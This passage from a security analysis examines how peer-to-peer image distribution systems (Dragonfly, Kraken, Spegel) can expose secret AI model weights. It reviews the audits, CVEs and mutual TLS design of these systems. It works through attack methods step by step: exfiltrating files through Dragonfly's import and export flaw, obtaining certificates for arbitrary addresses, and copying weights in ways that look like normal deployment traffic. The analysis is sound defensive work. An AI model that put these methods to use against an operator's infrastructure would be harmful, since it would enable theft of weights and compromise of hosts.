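Central caches can have this problem too. Gardener, an open-source system for managing Kubernetes clusters, offers a registry cache that lets anyone who can connect to it fetch private images without logging in, although the cache isn't open to the internet. Caching itself therefore separates the file from its permissions, and peer-to-peer distribution makes the consequences larger. According to Spegel's FAQ, an unauthorised program would otherwise have to land on a host that already had the private image, but Spegel makes the image available to every host in the cluster.

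The new Kubernetes check doesn't seem to close this wider gap. In August 2025 a user of Rancher's Slack forum, average-appointment-24470 (2025), asked whether the check would interfere with image sharing between hosts in K3s, a small version of Kubernetes that includes Spegel. Another user said it would not, because the sharing happens at a lower level, in the software that runs the containers.

### What the peers require

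Dragonfly's *Dfdaemon*, the reference configuration for version 2.5.0 of the peer daemon, has mutual TLS settings for the service that reports to other hosts which chunks a peer has. These settings are commented out, so the daemon ignores them until an administrator activates them. The configuration has no certificate settings for the separate ports that send the chunks. A username and password for the daemon's proxy, through which container software requests images, are also commented out.

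If an administrator turns on mutual TLS, a host must present a valid certificate to ask which chunks a peer has. The certificate shows that the host belongs to the installation, but not that it is allowed to have the model. The request doesn't show this either, since it contains only a host ID, a task ID and the numbers of the chunks the host wants. Dragonfly lets an administrator turn off all sharing from a host, which can then hold weights without serving them, but sharing is on by default.

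Uber lists "uploader authentication" and data protection through TLS as security features of Kraken. Uploader authentication controls who can put images into the system, but the feature list includes no control over who can download them, and the tracker provides peers "for any given blob". Uber's *core* package (2025) describes each peer by its ID, network address, zone and cluster, and by whether it is an origin. None of these fields records which blobs the peer may read. The ID is either random or a hash of the address, so it identifies a peer but doesn't prove anything about it.

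In Kraken, the store's permissions also do not apply to ordinary hosts, because the store receives only the origins' credentials. If an operator lets 50 hosts read a model in the store and refuses the other 1,950, those permissions do not restrict any of Kraken's agents.

Spegel's documentation is the most open about this problem. Container software doesn't send a registry's credentials to a mirror, which is sensible because doing so would give them to third parties. The documentation adds that Spegel couldn't validate the credentials even if it received them, and warns that it may not suit operators who need to separate access by credentials. According to Chainguard, which distributes a packaged version, Spegel mirrors every registry unless the operator names particular ones, and the optional username and password for its own registry service are unset by default.

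The version inside RKE2, another Kubernetes distribution, is better protected against outsiders. According to RKE2's *Embedded Registry Mirror*, a host needs a certificate from the cluster's own issuer to download images and a shared key to join the directory of which hosts have which images. But RKE2's documentation also says that the feature assumes "an equal level of privilege and trust between all cluster members", and that hosts can share private images without giving any credentials to the original registry. The K3s documentation has the same warning.

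| System | What the downloader names | What else it has to present |
|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly | Task ID and chunk numbers | Nothing by default; a certificate to query a peer's chunks if the operator turns on mutual TLS |
| Kraken | Blob | Uber lists authentication for uploaders only |
| Spegel | Digest or version label | Nothing by default; a username and password if the operator sets them |
| Spegel in RKE2 | Digest or version label | A certificate from the cluster's issuer |

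The certificates in the table cover all the models in an installation. They are only as reliable as the service that issues them. Trail of Bits' *DragonFly2 Security Assessment* (2023) found that Dragonfly's manager would issue certificates for arbitrary IP addresses.

RKE2 allows one coarser separation, by registry. Hosts exchange images from a registry only if each host's configuration lists that registry, so an operator could give a secret model its own registry and list it only on the 50 authorised hosts. This would prevent accidental copies, but an attacker who controls another host could add the registry to that host's configuration, and the host's certificate would still be valid.

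The source store usually cannot catch the problem, because hosts try it last. In a proposal for adding Spegel to Gardener, a host tries Spegel first, then the central cache, then a component that rewrites image addresses, and finally the original registry. Peerd, a similar tool from Microsoft, also finds the images stored on each host, advertises them to the other hosts and serves them on request.

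### Using a digest as permission

If a peer sends a file to anyone who supplies its digest, the digest works like a password. A SHA-256 digest has about 10^77 possible values, so nobody will guess it, and a host normally learns it from a manifest that the store provides only after checking credentials. Dragonfly gets some protection of this kind because its interface lets only programs on the same host list all cached files. A remote machine has to name the file it wants.

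The trouble is that systems use digests as names, and names end up in many places. Four of them matter here:

- Logs. Spegel's own sample log lines show the full digest of each requested layer, together with the IP address of the machine that requested it. Companies often copy logs to other systems, where many more people can read them.
- Manifests. Anyone who can read a model's manifest has all of its digests. A company may give many employees and automated tools access to manifests without intending to give them the weights.
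- The coordinator and directory. According to the project's description of Spegel, every host advertises the digests of the layers it has. In Dragonfly, someone with an access token for the manager can search for a cached file by its web address, as the documentation for Dragonfly's task manager explains.
- Deployment records. Spegel recommends a companion program that replaces version labels with digests whenever Kubernetes starts a new program, which puts the digest into a record that other users of the cluster may be able to read.

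Requesting images by digest is good for integrity, but it makes the digest harder to keep secret because operators have to write it into more configuration files. The RKE2 documentation recommends the practice because someone who can load an image onto one host could attach a familiar version label to a false image, which other hosts would then accept. An attacker can't fake a digest this way.

A digest is also a poor password because it never expires, it is the same for everyone, and an operator can't change it without changing the file. If an engineer leaves the company with a list of digests, the operator can't revoke that engineer's access without revoking everyone else's. A random token for each host, or a signed permission that expires after an hour, wouldn't have these problems.

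Dragonfly's task IDs can be even weaker. By default, Dragonfly derives the task ID for a container registry layer from the layer's digest. For other files, it normally computes the ID from the file's address, the chunk size and two optional labels. An attacker who knows that the company stores its models under addresses like s3://models/prod/v12/ may be able to work out the next address without a leaked digest.

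An attacker who has the task ID still needs chunk numbers, but these are easy to find. Dragonfly's code sets the chunk size by dividing the file size by 500, rounding up to a power of two and capping the result at 64 MiB, so a 140 GB file has 2,087 chunks, numbered 0 to 2,086. The peer will also report which chunks it has.

### How long a copy takes

Let S be the size of the file, B the bandwidth of the receiving host, k the number of peers sending to it and b the rate at which each one sends. The copying time is:

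T = S / min(B, k·b)

The copy runs at the peers' combined sending rate or the receiving link's speed, whichever is lower. Ten peers each sending 1 gigabit a second can exactly fill a 10-gigabit link, so copying 140 GB (1,120 gigabits) takes 1,120 / 10 = 112 seconds.

| Peers (k) | Rate of each (b) | Receiver's bandwidth (B) | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 18 min 40 s |
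| 10 | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 1 min 52 s |
| 50 | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 1 min 52 s |
| 50 | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s | 22 s |

More peers speed up the attacker's download until they fill the receiving host's link. The formula ignores the time the host takes to connect to peers and write to disk, so a real copy takes somewhat longer. It also covers only the copy inside the company's network. The attacker still has to get the file out, which may be much slower.

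Dragonfly's default upload limit is 50 GB (400 gigabits) a second per host. Few hosts have links that fast, so the link usually determines b. An operator can set a lower limit, but this only helps if someone notices the copy while it's in progress. An attacker who can take a whole day needs 13 megabits a second, or 1.3 from each of ten peers.

Theft is hard to notice because it involves the same actions as a deployment. When a company replaces a broken GPU host, the new host contacts the coordinator, connects to several peers and downloads every chunk as fast as it can. A thief's host does the same, using the same ports and software. Each of the ten peers sends only about 14 GB, so an alarm set to go off when one machine sends the full 140 GB won't be triggered.

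The traffic is also small compared with the normal load. Uber reports that its busiest Kraken cluster distributes more than a million blobs a day, including 100,000 of at least 1 GB. A 140 GB model in parts of just under 10 GB would add 15 blobs to those 100,000. At a company that only serves models, fewer transfers would mask the download, but most of them would look exactly like it.

The clearest difference is the identity of the receiver. Spegel logs the IP address of each requester, so a company could compare those addresses with the list of hosts in H and investigate any that don't appear there. If the company gave its daemons that list, they could refuse requests from any other host. A store that checks credentials logs a failure each time it refuses a host, which is a useful warning, while peers that accept every request log a successful download.

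### When sharing adds little risk

An operator could reply that this exaggerates the danger, because every host that serves the weights already has them to run the model. An attacker who controls such a host can copy the file from its disk and gains nothing by requesting it from a peer.

This is right for a fleet in which all the hosts run the same model and no other machine can connect to them. If the network in the earlier example contained only the 50 hosts in H, an attacker could get the model from any of 50 machines, with or without sharing. Sharing might even improve security. If every host downloads directly from the store, each needs a credential for it, and an attacker who steals one may be able to use it to read other models. In Kraken, only the origins need such credentials.

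But the argument depends on RKE2's condition of equal trust, which many fleets don't meet. The 1,950 other machines in the example have no copy of the weights, so an attacker on any of them gains the entire model. Those machines may also be easier to steal the weights from. A company can cut its GPU hosts off from the internet almost completely, but it can't do that to a web server. If the web server can download chunks from a GPU host, an attacker on it can send the weights out through a connection that the company has to keep open.

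Some clusters also have users from different organisations. The National Research Platform, which provides shared computing to researchers at many institutions, has stopped using Kraken and runs Spegel on most of the hosts that can support it, according to the platform's *Faster images download*. This is efficient for public software, but Spegel doesn't distinguish between users, so a research group on such a cluster couldn't rely on Spegel to keep its weights private.

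The argument also fails when a company runs several models, even if every machine is a well-protected GPU host. Suppose the 2,000 hosts form 40 groups of 50, and each group runs a different model. An attacker who compromises one host gets one model from its disk. If peers serve any host with a valid certificate, the attacker can also download the other 39. One of those may be far more valuable, such as an unreleased model that the company has put on only a few hosts. Using a separate swarm for each model would again limit the attacker to one model, provided that peers refuse requests from hosts outside their swarm.

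Hosts that change jobs are another exception, because they can still have weights they are no longer entitled to. By default, Dragonfly's daemon keeps a cached file for 30 days after its last use, even if the daemon restarts, and deletes it sooner only if the disk becomes more than 90% full. If five hosts leave H each week for other work, about 21 former members could still have the model at any time, so about 71 hosts could have a copy instead of 50.

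Those 21 hosts can continue to serve the chunks while they run something else, perhaps for a team that has no permission to use the model. Their new users may also be able to read the file directly from disk. The same applies to spare machines that a company preloads with models so that they can take over quickly in an emergency. To ensure that only hosts permitted to use a model hold its weights, an operator has to delete the cached chunks before giving a host a new job. RKE2's automatic clean-up won't delete images that staff have loaded from archive files, because RKE2 marks them to stay on the host.

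## Flaws in the peer software and its control services

Deleting old chunks protects a model only if the peer daemon works as intended. A flaw in the daemon can expose files that nobody meant to share, or let an attacker run programs on the host. Trail of Bits audited Dragonfly in 2023 and found a flaw that allowed both. In 2026, Dragonfly's developers were still fixing other problems from that audit.

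### Why the daemon is a good target

A peer daemon has to accept connections from any host that might want a chunk, while most programs on a GPU host need to accept them from only a few known machines. In a fleet of 2,000 hosts running the daemon, about 4 million host-to-host connections are possible (2,000 × 1,999), compared with 2,000 if each host connected only to a central store. The hosts usually run the same version of the daemon, so an exploit that works on one probably works on all.

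The daemon also writes data from other machines to disk, where other programs load it, and it may have more rights on the host than this requires. In *Dragonfly TAG-Security Security Assessment*, a review for the CNCF, Moore, Jadhav and Cappos (2025) questioned Dragonfly's defaults on Kubernetes. The defaults gave its containers direct access to some of the host's folders and allowed privilege escalation, in which a program gains more rights than the program that started it. The reviewers saw no clear reason for either setting. Both make it easier for an intruder who takes over the program inside a container to get out of it.

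### The 2023 audit

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund hired Trail of Bits to review Dragonfly, and two consultants spent four engineer-weeks on it from July 10 to 21, 2023. They read the code of the peer daemon, the scheduler and the manager, ran tools that search for common programming errors, and sent the daemon random input to see whether it would crash. They reported 19 findings: 5 of high severity, 1 medium, 4 low, 5 informational and 4 whose severity they couldn't determine.

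The consultants had two weeks, a short time for a system of this size, and they listed the areas they had not fully covered. They looked only briefly at how the manager logs users in, and they didn't thoroughly test how it authenticates Dragonfly's other components. They skipped the example deployments, the daemon's configuration code and the machine-learning features, and had no time to audit the cryptography. The lack of findings in these areas is not evidence that they are secure.

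The consultants who audited Dragonfly rated its authentication and access controls "weak", the only area to receive that rating. Part of the problem was that they couldn't tell whom the system was supposed to trust. For example, they didn't know whether the developers expected a peer to try to run its own programs on another peer's machine. Uber's engineers, by contrast, had written down that they controlled all the peers.

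Trail of Bits checked Dragonfly's fixes on August 18, 2023. Dragonfly had resolved 11 of the findings and partly resolved 5, while 3 remained unresolved. That sounds better than it is, because most of the resolved findings were minor. Of the five high-severity findings, Dragonfly had fully resolved only one:

| High-severity finding | Status on August 18, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Peers can read and write files on other peers | Partly resolved |
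| Attackers can make Dragonfly's servers send requests for them | Partly resolved |
| The manager issues certificates for arbitrary IP addresses | Unresolved |
| Integrity checks rely on MD5, a weak hash function | Unresolved |
| Very small files always travel over unencrypted HTTP | Resolved |

There is more to report about Dragonfly than about Kraken or Spegel because Dragonfly published its audit. This difference is not evidence that the other two are safer.

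### Reading and writing another peer's files

The most serious flaw for a company with secret weights involved Dragonfly's import and export functions. The import function copies a file from the host's disk into the daemon's cache so that other peers can download it. The export function copies a cached file to a chosen place on the disk. In the version that Trail of Bits examined, the daemon accepted import and export requests from other peers as well as from the host itself, and it didn't restrict which files or folders peers could name.

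An attacker could steal a file as follows:

1. The attacker tells another host's daemon to import a file, giving its location on that host's disk.
2. The daemon copies the file into its cache, where it becomes a shared file like any other.
3. The attacker downloads it through the interface that peers use for chunks.

In the consultants' example, the attacker takes the system's list of user accounts without presenting any credential. A GPU host has more valuable files, such as private keys, access tokens for the source store and the model weights. Even if a company used Dragonfly only for ordinary software and copied its secret model to the host in some other way, an attacker could still have had the daemon import the model. The attack worked on any file the daemon's account could read, so that account's permissions on the host matter a great deal.

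Writing was worse because it could give the attacker control of the host. The attacker would put a malicious program into the peer-to-peer network and wait for the target to cache a copy. The attacker could then request an export of that copy that overwrote the daemon's program file. The next time the daemon restarted, the host would run the attacker's program with all the daemon's privileges.

Changes to program files might not last in a container, because a container started afresh from its image discards them. Changes to the host's folders do survive, and Dragonfly's defaults gave its containers access to some of those folders. Mutual TLS would have restricted the attack to machines with a certificate, but the flaw in how the manager issued certificates undermined that protection.

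Trail of Bits rated the attack's difficulty as low and recommended confining the daemon to a single folder. Dragonfly instead stopped the export function from overwriting existing files. This made it harder to take over a host, but an attacker could still create new files, and many systems automatically run programs in certain folders. The change also didn't restrict reading, so an attacker could still steal weights. Dragonfly's developers told Trail of Bits that they would add a list of permitted files later.

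### Which version fixed it

The flaw received a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known vulnerability, on September 17, 2025, two years after the audit. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59352* (2025) lists the flaw, and *CVE-2025-59352* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists 2.1.0 as the version that fixed it.

The dates don't support the claim that Dragonfly 2.1.0 fixed the flaw that let peers read and write each other's files. Dragonfly (2023) announced that version on August 7, 2023, eleven days before Trail of Bits found that the flaw was still present. The announcement lists personal access tokens and other new features, but no fix for this flaw. Many of the audit's other fixes came in the next version, according to the changelog in NewReleases' *github dragonflyoss/dragonfly v2.1.1*, but that changelog doesn't include the change to the export function. Snyk's *Information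 Exposure* (2025), from a company that sells vulnerability scanning, gives 2.1.1 as the fixed version, but there is little more evidence for 2.1.1 than for 2.1.0.

Companies often look for known flaws with scanners that compare installed versions with such notices. A host running 2.1.0 would pass a scan based on the official notice, although it was probably still vulnerable.

The severity scores could also mislead an operator. INCIBE gives the flaw 9.8 out of 10 (critical) under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 6.9 (medium) under version 4. A company that urgently patches only critical flaws would urgently patch this one under version 3 but not under version 4. The higher score seems more accurate for a fleet in which every host holds valuable weights and can connect to every other host.

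The stronger reason to think current installations are safe from this flaw is that Dragonfly has replaced the daemon. The audited daemon was written in Go. Version 2.2.0 introduced a Rust replacement in January 2025 (Dragonfly, 2025), and a year later CNCF's *Dragonfly v2.4.0 is released* (2026) announced the end of the Go version.

Dragonfly named memory safety as a benefit of Rust, which prevents a large class of errors in how programs use memory. But Go prevents most of these errors too, and the file flaw wasn't a memory error. The old daemon accepted a file location from a stranger, which a program can do in any language. The new software still imports and exports files, and Dragonfly (2025) added a tool for this in version 2.3.0, intended partly for saved copies of AI models. The 2023 audit covered none of the new daemon's code, so a company that relies on it needs a more recent review.

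### Jobs without a login

Dragonfly's manager accepts jobs, such as a "preheat", which makes peers download a file before anyone needs it. Trail of Bits found that anyone who could connect to the manager could create, change or delete jobs without logging in. In the firm's example, an attacker creates hundreds of useless jobs and the manager stops responding to its administrators.

Dragonfly responded by adding new job addresses that required an access token, but it left the old ones open for another two and a half years, so an attacker could keep using them. NIST's *CVE-2026-24124 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version up to 2.4.1-rc.0 as affected. Dragonfly's changelog, *Releases*, shows that the project closed the old addresses in version 2.4.1 on January 23, 2026.

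GitLab's *CVE-2026-24124* (2026) lists leaked information, disruption and exhausted resources among the possible effects. For secret weights, the leak may matter most. A preheat job contains the address of the file to download, so someone who could read the jobs might learn about a new model before its release and work out its task ID without guessing the address.

Deleting jobs is more useful for sabotage. A company that preheats a model overnight expects its hosts to have the weights by morning. If an attacker deletes the job, the hosts may all start downloading when the new version goes live, the rush that preheating was meant to avoid.

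An operator could have prevented most of this by allowing only administrators' machines to connect to the manager's web interface. But that protection depends on the network, and it would not have stopped an attacker on one of those machines.

### Requests sent on an attacker's behalf

In server-side request forgery, an attacker who can't reach a service directly gets a server to contact it. The attacker gives the server an address, and the server sends a request there. A firewall lets the request through because it comes from a trusted server.

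A rented cloud machine can typically obtain temporary credentials from an internal address that outsiders can't reach. If an attacker can make the machine request that address and pass on the reply, the attacker may get the machine's access to the source store, and would then not need to collect chunks from peers.

Trail of Bits found three ways to forge requests in Dragonfly:

- A preheat job could name any address, and the manager would connect to it.
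- A peer could make another peer request a file from any address.
- Dragonfly's programs followed redirects, so a hostile web server could answer an innocent request by sending them on to an internal service.

By the time of the fix review, Dragonfly had dealt only with preheat jobs. The manager's new code refused to connect to private and other internal addresses. The consultants had recommended putting all destination checks in shared code, so that developers couldn't add them in one place and forget them in another.

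GitLab's *CVE-2026-54637* (2026), published in July, describes a request-forgery flaw in the scheduler, which lacked the protection that the manager already had. When a peer reported that it had downloaded a very small file, the scheduler fetched a copy from the address in the report without checking the address or requiring a login. An attacker could claim to be a peer and give the address of an internal service. The scheduler would then fetch the service's reply, store it as the contents of the file, and possibly pass it on to other peers.

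Weights are far too large to leak this way, but a credential might be small enough. GitLab rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10 and listed no loss of confidentiality, although its own description includes a way for data to get out. Version 2.4.4-rc.3 fixed the flaw. Trail of Bits had reported two other faults in the same function three years earlier, including its use of unencrypted HTTP, so Dragonfly's developers already had reason to examine it closely.

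Both flaws announced in 2026 were in the control services, which Dragonfly hadn't rewritten in Rust. These services don't usually handle the weights, but they connect to every part of the system that does.

### A good design that contains break-ins poorly

Moore and colleagues completed their assessment on January 29, 2025. They considered the architecture well thought out for distributing files efficiently but called the project "brittle" because an attacker who compromises one component can too easily affect the others.

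The flaws found in the audit of Dragonfly meant that, in 2023, an attacker on one host could read files that neighbouring hosts had not shared, and possibly run programs on those hosts. In a well-divided system, the attacker would get only the first host's files and perhaps whatever its neighbours shared. An attacker who took over Dragonfly's manager could also change the schedulers' settings. In each case, the receiving component accepted what it was sent because of where it came from.

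The reviewers recommended signing many kinds of data so that a component could check who had produced them. Their main example was the digests that peers use. They also asked for a log of sensitive actions, such as creating an access token, that would identify the user responsible. If someone stole a model using a new token, the log would show investigators who had created the token.

Several requests by Moore and colleagues repeated advice that Trail of Bits gave in 2023. Trail of Bits had recommended a threat-modelling exercise, in which developers list every way into each component and decide what to trust. Eighteen months later, Moore and colleagues suggested that the CNCF give the project resources for this exercise. They also asked for a follow-up audit "at some point".

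The assessment makes ten recommendations and links three of them to changes in Dragonfly's code. One change responds to concerns about full disks and slow downloads. Another responds to a request to use OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that automatically rates a project's security practices, and the third concerns software licences. The assessment links no change to its main criticism, that the components trust each other too much. Dragonfly's July 2025 announcement of version 2.3.0 also has a section on security improvements made in response to the assessment.

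Dragonfly's transfer protocol and its support for model hubs were both added after the audit, so the consultants could not have reviewed their code. When Dragonfly downloads a whole repository from a hub, it sends the large files through the peer-to-peer network and fetches the rest with Git, a version-control system, according to CNCF's *Dragonfly v2.5.0 is released!* (2026). That release also introduced a program that automatically adds Dragonfly to other software on a Kubernetes cluster, which the audit could not have covered either.

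### How a hostile peer delays a rollout

Moore and colleagues asked the Dragonfly project to explain how well its software withstands attacks that disrupt downloads, including pollution, in which a peer deliberately sends bad data. They wanted operators to understand how a peer-to-peer system changes their risks.

The crudest attack is to crash the daemon. Trail of Bits found that an import request with a missing field made the daemon use a value that didn't exist, which in Go causes an error called a panic. Elsewhere, the code that handled a failed request tried to use a result that the request had never returned. A panic can stop a whole program, but the daemon's server caught panics and returned an error message, so a malformed request would not necessarily take the host out of the swarm. Dragonfly fixed the error handling, made the missing field compulsory, and added a check on the length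 of digests, although Trail of Bits found a typo in that check.

A slow peer is harder to recognise than a crash. Suppose a host downloads a 140 GB model in 2,087 chunks from ten peers and one of them is hostile. If that peer accepts requests but never answers, and the daemon waits 30 seconds for each chunk before it tries another peer, the delay depends on how quickly the daemon gives up on the peer:

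- Dropping the peer after one failure costs about 30 seconds.
- Continuing to request a tenth of the chunks from it, one at a time, costs 209 × 30 = 6,270 seconds, or about 1 hour 45 minutes.

At full speed on a 100-gigabit link, the whole download takes 11 seconds.

A time limit alone isn't enough, because the hostile peer can send about 2.3 MB a second, deliver each 64 MiB chunk in 29 seconds and never exceed the limit. The daemon also has to compare its peers' speeds and drop those that are much slower than the rest. Kraken drops connections readily, which gives its agents some protection, but Dragonfly's scheduler uses speed reports that a hostile peer can falsify.

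Bad chunks do less damage than slow ones if the daemon checks every chunk as it arrives. Suppose again that one peer in ten is hostile and sends only bad chunks, and that the daemon picks a peer at random for each attempt. On average the host needs 1 / (1 − 0.1) = 1.11 attempts per chunk, so it downloads about 156 GB instead of 140 GB, which adds little more than a second at full speed. If the daemon stops using a peer after its first bad chunk, the host downloads almost no extra data.

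If the host can check only the complete file, however, a single bad 67 MB chunk spoils all 140 GB, and the host can't tell which of the ten peers sent it. The hostile peer can send another bad chunk on the next attempt.

Programming errors can have similar effects without an attacker. Dragonfly 2.3.0 fixed a bug that made clients download the same chunk repeatedly. Trail of Bits had also found that the daemon didn't count some of the data it fetched from the source store, so its speed limits didn't work properly. Dragonfly corrected the count before the fix review.

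Moore and colleagues also mentioned Smurf attacks, in which an attacker sends requests to many machines under the victim's address so that all their replies go to the victim. An attacker could do something similar in a peer-to-peer network if the coordinator accepts whatever address a peer reports. The attacker could register the victim's address as a source for a popular model, and hundreds of hosts would try to connect to it. The scheduler flaw of 2026 shows that Dragonfly used addresses from peers' reports without checking them, at least for very small files.

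An attacker can also keep a model off a host by filling its disk. If a host has a 2 TB disk with 600 GB in use, making it download 1.2 TB of useless files will bring the disk to 90% full, the level at which Dragonfly's daemon starts to delete cached files early. At a write speed of 2 GB a second, this takes ten minutes. An attacker could have used preheat jobs for this when those jobs required no login.

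The deletions may remove models a company has preloaded on spare machines for an emergency. If the daemon can't free enough space, the new model won't fit. Moore and colleagues warned that full disks and slow downloads can make clients crash or hang in unexpected ways, and Dragonfly replied with a link to a change in the new daemon's code. Operators can limit the damage by giving the cache its own disk or a fixed share of one, so that useless downloads can't use up the space the model server and operating system need.

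## How peers prove who they are

Several of Dragonfly's flaws let an attacker pose as a peer because the software accepted whatever identity the sender claimed. Mutual TLS can prevent this by making peers prove their identity with certificates, but only on connections that use it, and only if someone checks each host before issuing its certificate. Kraken doesn't appear to use mutual TLS between peers. Dragonfly offers it for messages about chunks but, since 2026, apparently not for the chunks themselves.

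### A mutual TLS connection from key to revocation

Suppose host 17 needs a model and the coordinator has given it the address of host 42, which has the chunks. Host 17 gets its certificate and uses it as follows:

1. Host 17's daemon creates a private key and the matching public key. It learns nothing about other hosts yet, and it has to trust its own random-number generator. If the company copies its hosts from a template that already contains a key, they all have the same one, and no later step can tell them apart.
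2. The daemon writes a certificate request with its public key and the name it wants, "host 17", and signs the request with the private key. The signature shows the issuer that the sender holds the private key. It doesn't show that the sender is host 17, because any machine can put that name in a request.
3. The issuer looks for other evidence, such as a one-time code that staff put on the host when they installed it, or a signed statement from the cloud provider about the machine. If the evidence is good, the issuer signs a certificate with the name, the public key and an expiry date. Every peer has to trust that the issuer made this check.
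4. Host 17 connects to host 42. Each sends a fresh random value and a temporary key, from which both calculate the keys that encrypt the rest of the connection. Host 42 presents its certificate and a signature over everything exchanged so far, and host 17 does the same. Someone who recorded an earlier connection can't reuse its signatures, because the random values are different each time.
5. Each host checks the other's certificate against its own copy of the issuer's certificate, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature. Host 17 also confirms that the name belongs to the host it meant to reach. Host 42 didn't choose its caller, so it has no expected name to compare. It learns only that the caller is host 17. Both hosts have to trust that their copy of the issuer's certificate is genuine.
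6. Each host compares the expiry date with its own clock, which it also has to trust. Software usually does this only when a connection opens, so a long transfer can continue after the certificate has expired.
7. If someone steals host 17's private key, the company revokes the certificate by adding it to a list that the issuer publishes. Host 42 learns about this only if it fetches the list, and it has to trust that its copy is recent.

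Revocation is hard to do well in a fleet. If the server that holds the revocation list goes down, peers must either refuse every connection, which stops the deployment, or accept certificates without checking whether they have been revoked. If they accept them, an attacker with a stolen key can keep using it by blocking access to the list.

Many operators rely on short-lived certificates, but these give limited protection against theft of the weights. A 140 GB model takes 1 minute 52 seconds to copy over a 10-gigabit link, so a thief with a stolen certificate could copy it 32 times before a one-hour certificate expired. The short lifetime protects only models deployed after the certificate expires.

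Operators can also undo step 5 with a setting, common in TLS software, that skips checking the other machine's certificate. The connection is still encrypted, but the other machine could be anyone's. Trail of Bits found in its 2023 audit that Dragonfly's manager skipped the check when it contacted outside services. Dragonfly fixed this by letting operators specify which issuers to trust.

### Identity and permission

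After the handshake, host 42 knows that its caller is host 17, but not whether host 17 may have this model.

The company could give each daemon a list of the hosts allowed to have each model. A host removed from the list loses access as soon as its peers receive the new list. Alternatively, the issuer could write the permission into the certificate, for example as part of the name. The daemons then need no list, but a host that moves to other work keeps its permission until its certificate expires.

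Both methods require a daemon that can compare a name with a requested file. If the daemon only checks the issuer's signature, the company could instead set up a separate issuer for each model. This works but is clumsy with 40 models.

Whichever method a company chooses, the peer has to apply it on every connection that carries chunks. If a peer checks identity on one port but sends the same data through a second port without checking, the first check doesn't protect the data.

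### What Kraken protects

In their 2019 talk, Wang and colleagues listed mutual TLS "for all communications with central components" among Kraken's security features, but noted on the same slide that traffic between peers "doesn't go through TLS (yet)". They added that data integrity was not a concern, presumably because Kraken names each blob by its digest. But a digest doesn't hide the data, so a network observer could read every chunk that one agent sent to another. This matters much more for secret weights than for ordinary software packages.

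There is no sign that this has changed. Uber (2025) lists four changes to encryption in the release notes for Kraken 0.1.6, published in August:

- Kraken no longer supports TLS 1.0, which dates from 1999.
- It deprecates TLS 1.1, from 2006, and changes the list of ciphers it accepts.
- It drops 3DES, an old cipher that works on blocks of 8 bytes. Such a cipher starts to leak information after about 34 GB under one key, less than a quarter of a 140 GB model.
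- It no longer falls back from HTTPS to unencrypted HTTP. With a fallback, an attacker who can block the encrypted connection may be able to make the software send the same data in the clear.

All four strengthen connections that already used TLS, and none of the entries adds TLS between agents. The documentation for version 0.1.24 of Kraken's core code, from June 2026, also lists no key or certificate among the fields that identify a peer.

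One of those fields is the 20-byte peer ID, which can be random or derived from the peer's address. A random ID is impossible to guess, but Uber includes the ID in the same record as the peer's address and port, so a host that receives the record can copy the ID and present it as its own.

An ID derived from the address is even easier to copy, because it is a hash of text such as "10.0.0.17:9000" and anyone who knows the address can calculate it. A peer that repeats the calculation confirms that the ID matches the address, but not that the machine using the ID is at that address.

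A Kraken peer reports its own address to the tracker. An agent can announce a different address from the one it listens on, because an agent inside a container often can't be reached at its internal address. The tracker therefore can't reject every agent whose announced address looks wrong. The peer's announcement also includes the field that marks whether it is an origin.

Mutual TLS with the tracker keeps machines without a certificate from registering. But an agent with a valid certificate could register under another agent's ID unless the tracker checks the ID against the certificate, and no part of the ID comes from the certificate. An attacker who knows an agent's address can also connect to that agent without contacting the tracker.

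Syncthing, a program that synchronises folders between people's computers, avoids this problem. According to its *Block Exchange Protocol v1*, peers exchange data over TLS 1.3, which provides encryption and authentication. Each device's ID is a hash of its certificate, so someone who copies the ID can't complete a handshake without the private key. Kraken could adopt a similar scheme fairly easily, since its agents already need certificates to contact the tracker.

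### Dragonfly's certificates for any address

Dragonfly had certificates in 2023, but a peer could get one in another peer's name. In the version that Trail of Bits audited, the manager was also the certificate issuer, and it handled a request like this:

1. It noted the IP address from which the request came.
2. It checked the signature on the request, which showed that the sender held the private key.
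3. It copied the IP addresses listed in the request into the certificate. It used the address from step 1 only if the list was empty.

A daemon that left the address list empty got a correct certificate, but an attacker could fill in the address of any other host. Dragonfly's developers knew the check was missing, because they had marked the place with the comment "TODO only valid for peer ip".

Suppose an attacker gets a certificate for 10.0.0.5, the address of a seed peer. To pose as the seed, the attacker must also receive its traffic, perhaps by claiming its address on the local network. When host 17 then connects to 10.0.0.5, it reaches the attacker's machine, and the certificate is valid and matches the address. Posing as a downloader is easier because the attacker connects to other peers directly, and any peer that accepts all certificates from the manager will accept the attacker's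 connection.

Trail of Bits concluded that the flaw made mutual TLS effectively useless. It recommended that the manager compare the requested address with the sender's address, and that Dragonfly revoke a peer's certificates when the peer's address changes. Addresses often change in a container system, where one program's address may soon pass to another.

Even with the recommended comparison, an outsider who could connect to the manager might have requested a certificate for their own address and passed the check. The consultants asked Dragonfly how the issuer verified who was requesting a certificate, how operators could replace or revoke certificates, and how peers could safely obtain the issuer's own certificate.

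In response, Dragonfly removed the code marked with the TODO comments but did not add the missing check. Trail of Bits reviewed the change and found that the vulnerability still existed.

Two years later, on September 17, 2025, the flaw became CVE-2025-59353. *CVE-2025-59353 Detail* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-59353* (2025) both list 2.1.0 as the version that fixed it. That claim is as doubtful as the same claim about the file flaw, because Dragonfly released 2.1.0 before that review.

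The flaw's severity score is 7.7 out of 10 in NVD's entry and 7.5 in GitLab's, under different versions of the scoring system. Both scores are calculated for an attacker who needs no login, and they include harm to data integrity but no loss of confidentiality. That seems too mild for a fleet that relies on certificates to keep strangers away from its weights, because a stranger who can get a certificate can download them.

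On the other hand, many installations had no working protection for the flaw to defeat. In a reference configuration from that period, Dragonfly turned off automatic certificates by default. An operator who turned them on could choose between three policies:

| Policy | Connections a server accepts | Connections a client makes |
|---|---|---|
| default | TLS and unencrypted | Unencrypted only |
| prefer | TLS and unencrypted | TLS only |
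| force | TLS only | TLS only |

Under "prefer", Dragonfly's own programs encrypted their connections, but an attacker could connect without TLS and so avoid presenting a certificate, which only "force" required. The flaw therefore did the most damage to the most careful operators, who had chosen "force" and probably believed it kept strangers out.

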